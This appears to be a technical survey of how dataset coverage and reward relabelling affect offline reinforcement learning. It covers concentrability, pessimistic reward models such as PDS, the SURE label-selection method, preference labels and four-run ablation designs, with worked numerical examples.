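# Testing how dataset coverage affects offline reinforcement learning with relabelled rewards

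## Fixed datasets, relabelled rewards and the meaning of coverage

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a fixed log of past behaviour, without being able to try actions itself. The log might hold the treatment histories of hospital patients, the movements of a robot arm, or the play of an earlier program in a simulator. Each entry records a situation, an action and the situation that came next. Learning also requires a reward, a number that scores each step, but in many logs the reward is missing or scores a different task. Researchers then attach a new reward to the old data, either by writing a rule or by training a model to predict it. This is called reward relabelling.

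A relabelled reward can favour behaviour that rarely appears in the log, in which case the log alone is not enough to tell whether the resulting policy is good. Researchers can investigate this with a coverage ablation, in which they deliberately remove part of the log, repeat the training and see what changes. Most published coverage ablations kept the original rewards, so they provide only indirect evidence about relabelled rewards.

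### States, policies and logs

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

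A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along the way. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return over a horizon of $H$ steps:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner receives a fixed set of trajectories, called the offline dataset, and cannot add to it. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the dataset. It is usually unknown and may have to be estimated from the actions in the dataset.

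The occupancy of a policy, $d^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the share of its time that the policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. If visits are discounted in the same way as rewards, the expected return is proportional to the sum of $d^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs. Relabelling replaces $r$ without changing the occupancy of any policy, but it can change which occupancy gives the highest expected return. The log generally predates the new reward. The true reward is the one researchers use to judge the finished policy, and the relabelled reward may differ from it.

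### Where relabelled rewards come from

The simplest source is a rule that computes the reward from the logged state, for instance 1 if a ball lies close to a chosen goal and 0 otherwise. OGBench, a current collection of simulated robot tasks, offers a version that works this way. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes five evaluation goals for each environment, with a fixed rule that relabels the logged transitions for each goal. A single log can therefore serve many tasks, and *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that every state along the stored trajectories could be used as a goal. A rule has no statistical error, since anyone can evaluate it on any logged state, but it can still reward something other than what its writer wanted.

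When no one can write a rule for the reward, a model can learn it from a labelled subset. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, fitted a reward model to a small amount of supervision, used it to annotate all the logged trajectories, and ran offline learning on the predicted rewards. They tested this on a simulated robot arm with about 8,000 logged episodes per task. The labels came from the simulator's reward and were either step-by-step labels on 16 to 47 episodes per task or only a mark of success on 181 to 371 episodes. Copying the successful episodes reached between a third and two thirds of the score that offline learning reached with the true reward. With their best reward model trained on success marks alone, offline learning came close to the true-reward score in several cases. They also found that policy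 learning worked quite well despite errors in the reward model. This is useful in practice, but it makes a good policy weaker evidence of a good reward model.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalises the setup as a labelled dataset, an unlabelled dataset, and a copy of the unlabelled dataset with estimated rewards filled in. In *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) often got good results by setting the missing rewards to zero, so estimating them is not always worthwhile.

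The remaining common source is pairwise preference. A person sees two short segments of logged behaviour and says which is better, and a model looks for rewards that would explain the choices. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, set out the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model. For two segments $\sigma^{(1)}$ and $\sigma^{(2)}$, each $k$ steps long, let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of the model's rewards over the steps. Then

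$$P(\sigma^{(1)}\succ\sigma^{(2)})=\frac{\exp(R_1/\tau)}{\exp(R_1/\tau)+\exp(R_2/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how sharply preferences follow rewards. With $\tau = 1$ and a gap of 2 between the sums, the model gives the better segment an 88% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the recorded choices (by minimising the cross-entropy loss), and the fitted function then labels every transition in the log.

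Only the gap between $R_1$ and $R_2$ enters the formula. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises both sums equally, so the choices cannot determine the constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that the zero level of reward models is arbitrary in general. This can matter a good deal in control tasks. For example, if an episode ends when a walking robot falls over, a large positive constant makes staying upright worth more than walking. Fitted rewards can also be too bunched towards the middle of their range. Yang and colleagues found this with Bradley-Terry rewards on two simulated walking-robot tasks, where control based on them earned clearly less than control based on the true reward.

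Both kinds of reward model are fitted to a labelled subset of the log, so transition coverage and label coverage can differ. Transition coverage is how well the logged transitions, labelled or not, represent the states and actions a policy would reach. Label coverage depends only on the transitions or comparisons used to fit the reward model. If a log has good transition coverage but poor label coverage, most of its rewards are predictions for transitions unlike the labelled ones, whatever the learner does next.

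### Why learning goes wrong outside the data

Many offline algorithms learn a function $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. The optimal version satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

and the learner repeatedly adjusts its estimates to bring the two sides together. The state, the action and the next state all come from the log. The maximum does not. It ranges over every action available in $s'$, including actions that the log never pairs with that state, and for those the learner has only what a neural network extrapolates.

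Suppose a state has ten actions, each truly worth 5. The log contains two of them, and the learner estimates those two well. Its estimates for the other eight have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of the eight is about 1.4 on average. Because the learner uses the highest estimate, it expects roughly 6.4 from an action worth 5. The equation then carries this overestimate, slightly discounted, into the value of the preceding state, and from there further back. An agent with access to the environment would try the action, receive 5 and correct its estimate. An offline learner cannot test its prediction this way, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

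A policy that acts differently from the behaviour policy also reaches different states, where its estimates are worse and its mistakes carry it further from the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this problem with a theorem about imitation. Suppose a learner has correct action labels for every logged state and still errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. Over $H$ steps, the best possible guarantee on its mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, whereas a learner that can gather labels in the states it actually reaches gets $H\epsilon$. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, and leaving a constant aside, the second bound is one mistake and the first is 100, which guarantees nothing because there are only 100 steps.

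*Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) reports a small experiment in a simple gridworld with a plain Q-learning agent (DQN), which has no protection against unlogged actions. The agent failed when trained on an expert's log but did well on a log of random behaviour, because the random log contained nearly everything the agent might need to evaluate.

The general remedy is pessimism, which means marking down or avoiding actions with little data behind them. Behaviour regularisation does this by keeping the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, for example by limiting how far the two may differ. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the training loss that pushes Q-values down across all actions and back up on the logged ones, so that unlogged actions look worse. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes as in-sample learning, never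 evaluates an unlogged action. It estimates what the better logged actions are worth, then imitates logged actions, giving more weight to those that beat the estimate. Count-based methods subtract an explicit penalty. In *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), this penalty is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the state-action pair occurs in the log, so a pair that occurs 100 times gets about a tenth of the penalty of a pair that occurs once.

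The amount of pessimism has to be chosen carefully. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* trained CQL on a gridworld log that mixed policies of different quality. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the agent found the best route, which was 13 steps long. At 0.1 and 1 it settled on a 17-step route, and at 0.001 it failed to learn and took 500 steps. The rewards and log were the same in every run. The penalty weight matters when a training result is used as evidence about the reward, because strong pessimism pulls a policy towards the logged behaviour almost regardless of the reward. This is the reason for retraining with placeholder rewards, which carry no information about the task.

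### Support, density and the coverage of a policy

Researchers use the word "coverage" loosely, and confusing its senses leads to faulty arguments about missing data. One sense is support, the set of state-action pairs that the logging process visits with non-zero probability. If the behaviour policy always turns left at a junction, right turns there are outside the support, however long the policy runs. A finite log can also miss pairs inside the support by chance. Another sense is density, which is how often a pair appears. A right turn taken once in a million visits is inside the support, but the learner has almost no data about it.

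Neither support nor density mentions what the data are for. Coverage in the sense that matters for learning is relative to a policy, and asks whether the log contains the pairs which that particular policy would visit, in roughly the proportions in which it would visit them. The standard measure is the concentrability coefficient. Writing $\mu(s,a)$ for the share of the log at a pair,

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

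Suppose a policy spends 20% of its time on one pair, such as moving forward through a narrow doorway, and that pair makes up 1% of the log. The ratio for that pair is 0.20/0.01 = 20. All other pairs together account for 80% of the policy's time and 99% of the log, an average ratio of about 0.8. If none of them exceeds 20, the coefficient is still 20, because it is defined by the worst pair. This log therefore needs 20 times as many transitions as a log made by the policy to contain the same number of doorway examples. Whether that is a problem depends on the log's size, since 1% of a million transitions is 10,000 examples and 1% of a thousand is 10.

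If the policy visits a pair outside the support, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is infinite. Steier (2025) states in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. These usually concern generalisation, for instance that a network's values carry over correctly from nearby states. Such assumptions may hold, but they cannot be confirmed from the log.

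Theorists assume coverage in either a strong or a weak form. All-policy coverage, the strong form, requires a single finite bound on the ratio that holds for every possible policy. In Go, as Che observes, some policy can reach almost any position, so the log would have to contain nearly everything. Logging all pairs evenly satisfies the condition, but the coefficient and the amount of data needed then grow with the number of states. Single-policy coverage, the weak form, requires only that the log contain the pairs visited by one policy, ideally an optimal one. A log of competent human driving might meet this requirement while containing hardly any examples of driving into a wall.

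Under single-policy coverage, a log that covers the best route may contain little evidence that the other routes are worse. A learner that maximises over uncertain values may then leave the good route for an unlogged action whose value it has overestimated. Pessimism guards against this. The guarantees that Che collects for single-policy coverage rely on it, and they establish only that the learned policy is nearly as good as the covered one, not that it is the best possible. Coverage alone is also not sufficient. Che cites a proof by Foster and colleagues in which the all-policy coefficient is at most 16, yet the amount of data needed still grows with the number of states. This happens because the log includes situations that no policy could reach, such as a cleaning robot that someone has placed on a shelf.

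Single-policy coverage describes how well a dataset covers a policy that is good under a particular reward. When relabelling the rewards makes a different policy optimal, the relevant occupancy and coverage coefficient change too, even though the transitions in the dataset stay the same. A dataset that has produced good results under its original reward may therefore cover the new optimal policy poorly.

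### The D4RL datasets

Most of the experiments in later sections use D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that pairs logs with simulators for scoring the finished policies. In its best-known tasks, three simulated bodies (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d) must move forward. Each body has several logs, which differ in the policies that generated them.

| Dataset | Policies behind the log | Likely coverage |
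|---|---|---|
| random | one randomly initialised policy | varied actions, but only in states that aimless movement reaches |
| medium | one policy whose training stopped early | a narrow band around a mediocre gait |
| medium-replay | every policy on the way to medium level, from the learner's stored experience | broad, from falling over to mediocre |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert data and data from a weaker policy | two bands, one good and one poor |
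| expert | one fully trained policy | a narrow band around a good gait |

These logs also differ in size. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (2026) lists 1,000,000 transitions for HalfCheetah medium, 202,000 for medium-replay and 2,000,000 for medium-expert. Comparing two of them therefore changes the quality, spread and amount of data at once. Separating their effects requires a matched-size control, a comparison run with the same amount of data removed at random.

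Maze2D and AntMaze test whether a learner can stitch together parts of different trajectories. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, the learner can go from A to C although no logged trajectory did. In Maze2D, a planner steers a ball to a series of random goals, and the learner must then reach a fixed goal. AntMaze replaces the ball with a four-legged robot and gives a reward only when the robot reaches the goal. Its "diverse" logs use random starts and goals, and its "play" logs use hand-picked ones. Many of these logs in effect already have relabelled rewards, since the controller was heading for one goal and the reward is for reaching another. The concentrability coefficient allows for stitching because it compares visits to single state-action pairs, not whole trajectories. Stitching also complicates removal tests, because deleting every successful trajectory may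 still leave enough data to reach the goal.

D4RL dates from 2020. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL's standard tasks as saturated since 2024, and the logs depend on unmaintained simulator software. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call it the default benchmark for offline learning. They have regenerated the maze and manipulation data on current software, but their locomotion logs are new datasets with stronger experts (1.34 times the D4RL reference return on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d), so a score of 100 on them represents a higher return than in older papers.

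*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) surveys newer benchmarks, including V-D4RL, which replaces exact states with camera images, and D5RL, which has more realistic robots and a mixture of scripted, teleoperated and play data. *OGBench* (2024), with 8 types of environment and 85 datasets, is the most relevant of them here because some of its logs vary coverage by design. According to *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026), OGBench's "stitch" logs contain only short pieces of longer routes, and its "noisy" manipulation logs have greater state-action coverage but lower quality.

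Suppose someone relabels a maze log with a new goal and the trained policy reaches it. The result is supported if the log held good evidence about the route and the new reward led the policy to take it. The result is reward-insensitive if the logged behaviour already led past the goal and pessimism would have reproduced that behaviour under almost any reward. The result is extrapolated if the policy crossed a stretch with little or no logged data because the predicted rewards or values happened to be right, and such a policy may fail at the next goal. The score is the same in all three cases, so it cannot distinguish between them.

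## How missing data affects the reward model and the policy separately

When a fitted model supplies the rewards in a log, deleting part of the log can lower the final score in two ways. If the deleted transitions were labelled, the reward model has fewer examples to fit, and its predictions may change even on the remaining transitions. The policy learner also loses the evidence those transitions gave of where their actions lead. Losing labels does not affect a reward written as a rule.

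People can add missing labels to an existing log, but replacing missing transitions requires collecting new behaviour, which offline learning is often meant to avoid.

### Reward uncertainty and the pessimistic reward

A linear reward model makes the cost of losing labels easy to calculate. Each state-action pair has a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ numbers, and the model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$. Ridge regression chooses the weights that best fit the labels, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build their method, Provable Data Sharing (PDS), on this model. The uncertainty of a prediction is

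$$\sigma(s,a)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)},\qquad \Lambda=\lambda I+\sum_{\text{labelled}}\phi\phi^\top$$

The matrix $\Lambda$ records which directions in feature space the labels cover, and a reward prediction is uncertain when its features point in a direction with few labels. Unlabelled transitions do not enter the sum in $\Lambda$, so adding more of them does not change the uncertainty about the reward.

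In the simplest case, each state-action pair belongs to one cell, each cell has its own feature, and $\lambda=1$. The uncertainty in a cell with $n$ labels is then $1/\sqrt{1+n}$. It is 1 with no labels, falls to 0.5 after 3, and reaches 0.1 only after 99.

PDS subtracts a multiple of this uncertainty from the predicted reward and replaces anything negative with zero:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\max\{\phi(s,a)^\top\hat\theta-\alpha\,\sigma(s,a),\;0\}$$

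Here $\hat\theta$ is the fitted weight vector, and $\alpha$ is a confidence width large enough that $\tilde r$ very probably never exceeds the true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 in every cell, the labels are accurate and $\alpha$ is 1. A cell with 99 labels gets a pessimistic reward of 0.89, a cell with 3 labels gets 0.25, and a cell with none gets 0. Part of the shortfall comes from the ridge penalty, which shrinks the estimates to 0.99, 0.75 and 0. The cells are equally good, but a policy trained on these rewards will favour the one with the most labels. In cells with no labels, PDS does the same as labelling the data with zero, which is cautious only because the method assumes that rewards are never negative.

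Realistic features overlap, so unlike with separate cells, labels for one state-action pair can reduce the uncertainty of another. Take two cells with 99 labels each, and a third state-action pair that has no labels and whose features are the average of theirs. The formula gives the third pair an uncertainty of 0.07, lower than the 0.1 of either labelled cell. This low uncertainty is justified if the reward is linear in the features. Otherwise, the prediction can be far off despite its low uncertainty. When an ablation barely changes $\sigma$, the deleted labels may have been redundant, or they may only appear redundant because of the chosen features.

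### The two-term bound

Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, use the PDS reward model and bound how much return the learned policy $\hat\pi$ can lose against the optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\Gamma_{\text{off}}(\mathcal D)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi^*}}\left[\sigma(s,a)^2\right]}$$

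The term $\Gamma_{\text{off}}$ depends on the transitions in the log $\mathcal D$, but not on which of them have labels. The other term is the reward uncertainty averaged over the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits. The bound holds with high probability when transitions and rewards are linear in the features and the policy learner is itself pessimistic.

The proof shows why the average runs over the optimal policy's visits. It splits the lost return into three parts. The first is the amount by which the pessimistic reward undervalues the optimal policy, which is at most $2\alpha\sigma$ at each step and produces the uncertainty term. The second is the learned policy's shortfall under the pessimistic reward, which the offline learner's guarantee limits to $\Gamma_{\text{off}}$. The third is any overvaluation of the learned policy, which cannot be positive because the pessimistic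 reward never exceeds the true one. A plain reward model, however, may overvalue a region that the optimal policy never enters and lead the learned policy there, so labels missing far from the optimal policy's path can also lower the return.

Suppose there are ten cells and the optimal policy spends 10% of its time in each. Nine have 99 labels and one has none. The root-mean-square uncertainty is

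$$\sqrt{0.1\times 1^2+0.9\times 0.1^2}=\sqrt{0.109}\approx 0.33$$

The reward uncertainty under the policy is 0.33 when nine cells have 99 labels each and the tenth has none. It would be 0.1 if all ten had 99. The policy spends a tenth of its time in the unlabelled cell, but that cell contributes more than nine tenths of the squared uncertainty. Adding three labels there lowers the uncertainty to 0.18, whereas doubling the labels in the other nine cells takes 891 more labels and lowers it only to 0.32.

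### What the bound assumes about the transitions

$\Gamma_{\text{off}}$ does not always change sensibly when data is deleted. This does not affect Zhang and colleagues' argument, because they keep the transitions fixed and vary only the labels. Their appendix begins with a result for pessimistic value iteration in which the data term is an average of transition uncertainty over a policy's occupancy. They then replace the average with the maximum over the pairs in the log, which makes the term independent of the reward. They argue informally that pessimism keeps the learned policy inside the support of the log, but the original average is over the occupancy of the best possible policy for the pessimistic reward, and nothing in the algorithm keeps that policy inside the log.

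The maximum uncertainty over logged pairs can fall when an ablation removes data. If nine cells hold 99 transitions each and a tenth, a doorway, holds 3, the maximum is 0.5, at the doorway. Deleting those three transitions removes the doorway from the log, so the maximum falls to 0.1 and the data term shrinks to about a fifth of its size. The bound therefore tightens even though the log has become worse. The average uncertainty correctly rises in this example, from 0.14 to 0.19 for a policy that spends a tenth of its time in each cell.

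The bound that Hu and colleagues prove for PDS keeps the optimal policy's coverage in both terms:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2c\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3\zeta_1}{N_0C_0+N_1C_1}}+\frac{4\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2\zeta_2}{N_0C_0}}$$

There are $N_0$ labelled and $N_1$ unlabelled transitions, $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $c$ is a constant, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are logarithmic factors. $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well the labelled and unlabelled sets cover the optimal policy. With one feature per cell, each $C$ is the reciprocal of its set's concentrability coefficient, so a set with a coefficient of 20 has a $C$ of 0.05, and 10,000 of its transitions count as 500. Labelled transitions appear in both terms and unlabelled ones only in the first, so deleting a labelled transition increases both terms. If the labelled set loses every example of a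 state-action pair that the optimal policy uses, $C_0$ falls to zero and the bound becomes infinite.

Neither bound predicts an ablation curve, because both are loose upper bounds on the loss. In the ten-cell example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, labels are noise-free and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so no policy can lose more than 100. The confidence width $\alpha$ is about 3.2, which makes the reward term alone about 209 with one cell unlabelled and about 63 with 99 labels in every cell. The actual loss could be zero in both cases. The theory does predict that, with a pessimistic reward, deleting labels away from the optimal policy's route should add little to the loss, while deleting them along the route may add a lot.

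The effects of missing data on the reward model and the policy are also linked, because removing transitions from the log removes the chance to label them. Zhang and colleagues show that if the log misses a feature direction that the optimal policy uses, no choice of labels can make up for it.

### Separating the two effects with four runs

A coverage ablation that deletes data and retrains everything measures the combined effect on the reward model and the policy. To separate the two effects, researchers can fit the reward model on either the full or the thinned log, train the policy on either log, and run all four combinations. They evaluate every policy with the true reward. The returns below are invented.

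| | Policy trained on full data | Policy trained on thinned data |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted on full data | 90 | 70 |
| Reward model fitted on thinned data | 84 | 45 |

Thinning only the reward model's data lowers the return by 6 points, and thinning only the policy's data lowers it by 20. Thinning both gives a return of 45, which is 19 points below the 64 expected if the two losses added up. This interaction remains if the proportional losses are multiplied instead, which predicts a return of about 65.

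With an interaction this large, the size of each effect depends on whether the other component also has missing data. The thinned reward model lowers the score by 6 points when the policy has all its transitions and by 25 when it does not. A researcher who ran only the 84-point combination would conclude that the missing data hardly affect the reward model, which would be wrong when the policy also trains on the thinned log. Full transition data may let the policy keep to a good route despite some badly predicted rewards, whereas thinned data may leave it with routes where those errors determine the outcome. The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. This happens if the thinned reward model already gives a region zero reward and the policy stays out of it, because deleting the transitions there does not lower the score further.

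These comparisons need many random seeds. On logs of mixed quality, Hu and colleagues report standard deviations of about 10 points across seeds for three of their four PDS results. With that spread and five independent seeds per run, the 19-point interaction has a standard error of about 9, and the 6-point reward effect cannot be distinguished from noise. With fifty seeds, the standard errors fall to about 2.8 for the interaction and 2 for the reward effect. Each of the three thinned runs also needs a matched-size control, making seven conditions in total.

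Some of the mixed runs are more realistic than others. Fitting the reward model on thinned data and training the policy on the full log matches the common case of a log with good transition coverage but poor label coverage. The opposite combination could not arise if the missing behaviour had never been recorded. The policy learner has no transitions from the deleted region, but the reward model was fitted to labels from there, and those labels still influence its predictions on neighbouring transitions. The 70 points therefore help diagnose the effect of the missing transitions, but probably overstate how well the method would do on a smaller log.

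If a feature map, a reward normalisation or an estimate of the behaviour policy is computed from the full log, even the run with both parts thinned uses information from the deleted data. Thinning the labels can also change how pessimistic the practical version of PDS is. This version trains ten reward networks, takes the lowest prediction, and subtracts $k$ times the standard deviation of the predictions. It sets $k$ to 25 times the relative gap between the mean predicted rewards on labelled and unlabelled transitions. If those means are 2.0 and 1.5, $k$ is about 6.3. If thinning the labels lowers the first mean to 1.6, $k$ falls to about 1.6, and the method becomes less pessimistic everywhere, including where no label has changed. An ablation should hold $k$ fixed, or at least report it.

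Hu and colleagues ran something close to half of the four-run design. They trained on 50,000 labelled transitions from one D4RL log together with 100,000 unlabelled transitions from another, using five seeds. The labels were the benchmark's true rewards, and the reward model predicted rewards for the unlabelled transitions.

| Task | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Plain prediction | PDS | True reward throughout |
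|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | expert | random | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | random | expert | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | expert | random | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | random | expert | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

Reward labels on aimless movement were enough to train good policies when the unlabelled transitions showed expert behaviour. Labels on expert behaviour produced worse policies when the unlabelled transitions were random, which suggests that the policy's training data mattered more than the reward model's. However, the policy had twice as much expert data in the first case as in the second, which may explain some of the difference.

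The last column is stranger, because policies trained on the true reward did worse than policies trained on PDS rewards in all four rows. The return here therefore cannot measure how accurate the rewards were. The PDS scores with expert labels are also unstable. The appendix of the same paper gives 77.6 instead of 39.5 for Walker2d, and 61.5 instead of 42.7 for Hopper. On the same Walker2d data, the score for plain prediction rose from 2.9 to 39.6 when the reward network made two passes over the labels instead of one. Training details can evidently change the score as much as a large deletion would.

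### Experiments that thin only the labels

Zhang and colleagues provide a better test of how much of the effect comes from the reward model. They removed all the rewards from several logs, kept every transition, and restored the true reward for a small number of transitions. They used a PDS model to predict the remaining rewards and IQL to train the policy. Each method started from the same 64 random labels, added more in batches of 64, and ran 50 times on each task.

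Their selection method, SURE, tries to label the transitions that the bound singles out. The optimal policy's occupancy is unknown during selection, so SURE uses a substitute. After each batch, it trains a policy on the current rewards and picks out the transitions with the highest estimated value. It then finds the unlabelled transitions that lead towards them, using successor features, which predict the features a policy will visit. Each candidate's score is this reachability multiplied by $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$. A tenth of the reachability weight follows the logged behaviour, in case the early value estimates are poor.

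The table gives the percentage of distinct states that had to be labelled for the policy to reach 95% or 80% of the return it earned with all rewards present. HalfCheetah refers to the medium-replay log.

| Task and target | SURE | Uniform choice | Uncertainty only | Reachability only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2d-Medium, 95% | 0.20 | 2.25 | 1.96 | 1.46 |
| Maze2d-Medium, 80% | 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
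| Maze2d-Large, 95% | 0.15 | 2.88 | 2.79 | 2.51 |
| Maze2d-Large, 80% | 0.06 | 2.38 | 2.12 | 0.16 |
| HalfCheetah, 95% | 0.71 | 7.06 | 2.49 | 4.10 |
| HalfCheetah, 80% | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

In Maze2d-Medium, 0.20% of the two million transitions is about 4,000 labels, compared with about 45,000 for uniform choice. In HalfCheetah, the figures are about 1,400 and 14,000. Uniform choice is a control with the same number of labels at each budget, so the gap reflects which transitions are labelled.

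Where the labels are placed matters earlier in the mazes than in HalfCheetah. The mazes give a reward only at the goal, so most randomly chosen labels are zeros from irrelevant parts of the maze, and uniform selection is already far behind at 80% of the full return. HalfCheetah gives a reward at every step. About 600 to 700 labels were enough to reach 80% of the full return under all four methods in the table, and the choice of labels made a difference only after that. However, IQL may get most of its HalfCheetah return by staying close to the logged behaviour, whatever the reward. The experiment did not include a run with a placeholder reward to rule this out.

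Well-placed labels also help learners other than IQL. With CQL and the behaviour-regularised TD3+BC, SURE reached 90% of the full return using about a fourteenth to a quarter of the labels that uniform choice needed. SURE also did well in small artificial environments where the linear assumptions hold exactly. With 48 states and 4,096 transitions, it needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the full return, while uniform choice needed 132. On Maze2d-Large, selecting labels with SURE took about 20 times as much computation as uniform choice.

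The uniform column implies that deleting nine tenths of the HalfCheetah labels at random would reduce the return by less than 5%. A coverage ablation that found such a small loss would not prove that the policy does not depend on the labels, because deleting as many labels from a few important places might do much more harm. The experiment shows that a small set of labels is sufficient, but not whether any particular set is necessary. Testing necessity would mean starting from the fully labelled log, deleting the labels that SURE chose, and refitting the reward model. Neighbouring labels might well make up for the deleted ones.

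### Labels on whole trajectories and on comparisons

Often a person can judge only a whole episode, not each transition, and then label coverage is worse than the number of labelled transitions suggests. *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Wise Reward* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies logs in which each trajectory carries only the sum of its rewards. Its method divides the sum among the steps by regression and applies two separate penalties, one for uncertainty about rewards, based on the features of whole trajectories, and one for uncertainty about transitions, based on single steps. If every logged trajectory passes through the same doorway and then the same corridor, we cannot tell from the totals which of the two earned the reward, even though the log records where each step leads.

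In the linear case, the bound on the lost return scales as $dH^3/\sqrt N$ for $N$ trajectories of length $H$, compared with $dH^2/\sqrt N$ when every step has its own reward. Taken at face value, the extra factor of $H$ means that matching the guarantee for step-by-step rewards takes $H^2$ times as many trajectories, or 10,000 times as many for episodes of 100 steps, though practical methods may need far fewer.

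Comparisons give even less information. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to narrow down the plausible return functions, but each comparison constrains only the difference in return between its two trajectories. Whatever the trajectories share cancels out, like the added constant in the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose two segments go through the same doorway, one to cell A and the other to cell B, and suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each comparison reveals the difference in return directly. After 99 comparisons, the uncertainty about the difference between A and B is 0.10. The uncertainty about A alone is still 0.71, and the uncertainty about the doorway is still 1, the same as before any labelling. Counting how often the doorway appears in the comparisons would therefore wrongly suggest that its label coverage is excellent.

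The loss is less serious than it looks from these numbers, because choosing between A and B requires only the difference between them, and the uncertainty measure has to account for this. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) subtracts a baseline from the reward before bounding its error, without changing the optimal policy, and defines a concentrability coefficient for preferences relative to the distribution of compared trajectories. When the transition probabilities are also unknown, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a separate coefficient for them, which compares the transition model's error where the target policy visits with its error on the logged data. A log that scores well on one of these coefficients can still score badly on the other.

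The choice of comparisons matters for the same reason as the choice of single labels. *OPRIDE* trains several reward models and a value function for each, then requests a comparison of the two trajectories whose estimated difference in value varies most across the models. The aim is to learn which policy is best, so reward errors that do not affect that choice need no correction. The method performed well on some simulated robot-arm tasks after only ten comparisons.

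Deleting a segment from a log with preference labels also removes every comparison that includes it, along with the information those comparisons gave about the other segments. Step-by-step labels do not have this side effect. If a region appears in 10% of segments and the pairs are random, deleting those segments removes 19% of the comparisons. A matched-size control therefore has to remove the same number of comparisons as well as the same number of transitions.

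## Measuring how far the reward and the policy have moved

After deleting part of a log and retraining, researchers need to know how far the relabelled reward and the policy have each moved. Two rewards can differ on every transition and still favour exactly the same behaviour, so the obvious measure of change in the reward, the average gap between its predictions before and after the deletion, can mislead.

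### Different numbers, same optimal policy

Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so the best policy stays the best. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that the raw distance between two rewards can misrepresent how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by a hundred moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, and a very small reward is close to its negation even though the two rank policies in opposite orders.

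Potential-based shaping is harder to spot. Let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on $s$ and $a$, choose any function $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and set

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along a trajectory, the potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so after $T$ steps only $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The starting state does not depend on the policy, and the other term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, so the ranking of policies stays the same. For example, in a maze that gives a reward only at the goal, with the potential set to minus the distance to the goal and $\gamma = 0.9$, a step from three cells away to two earns an extra 1.2, and a step from two cells away to three loses 0.7. This changes nearly every reward in the log without changing the optimal policy.

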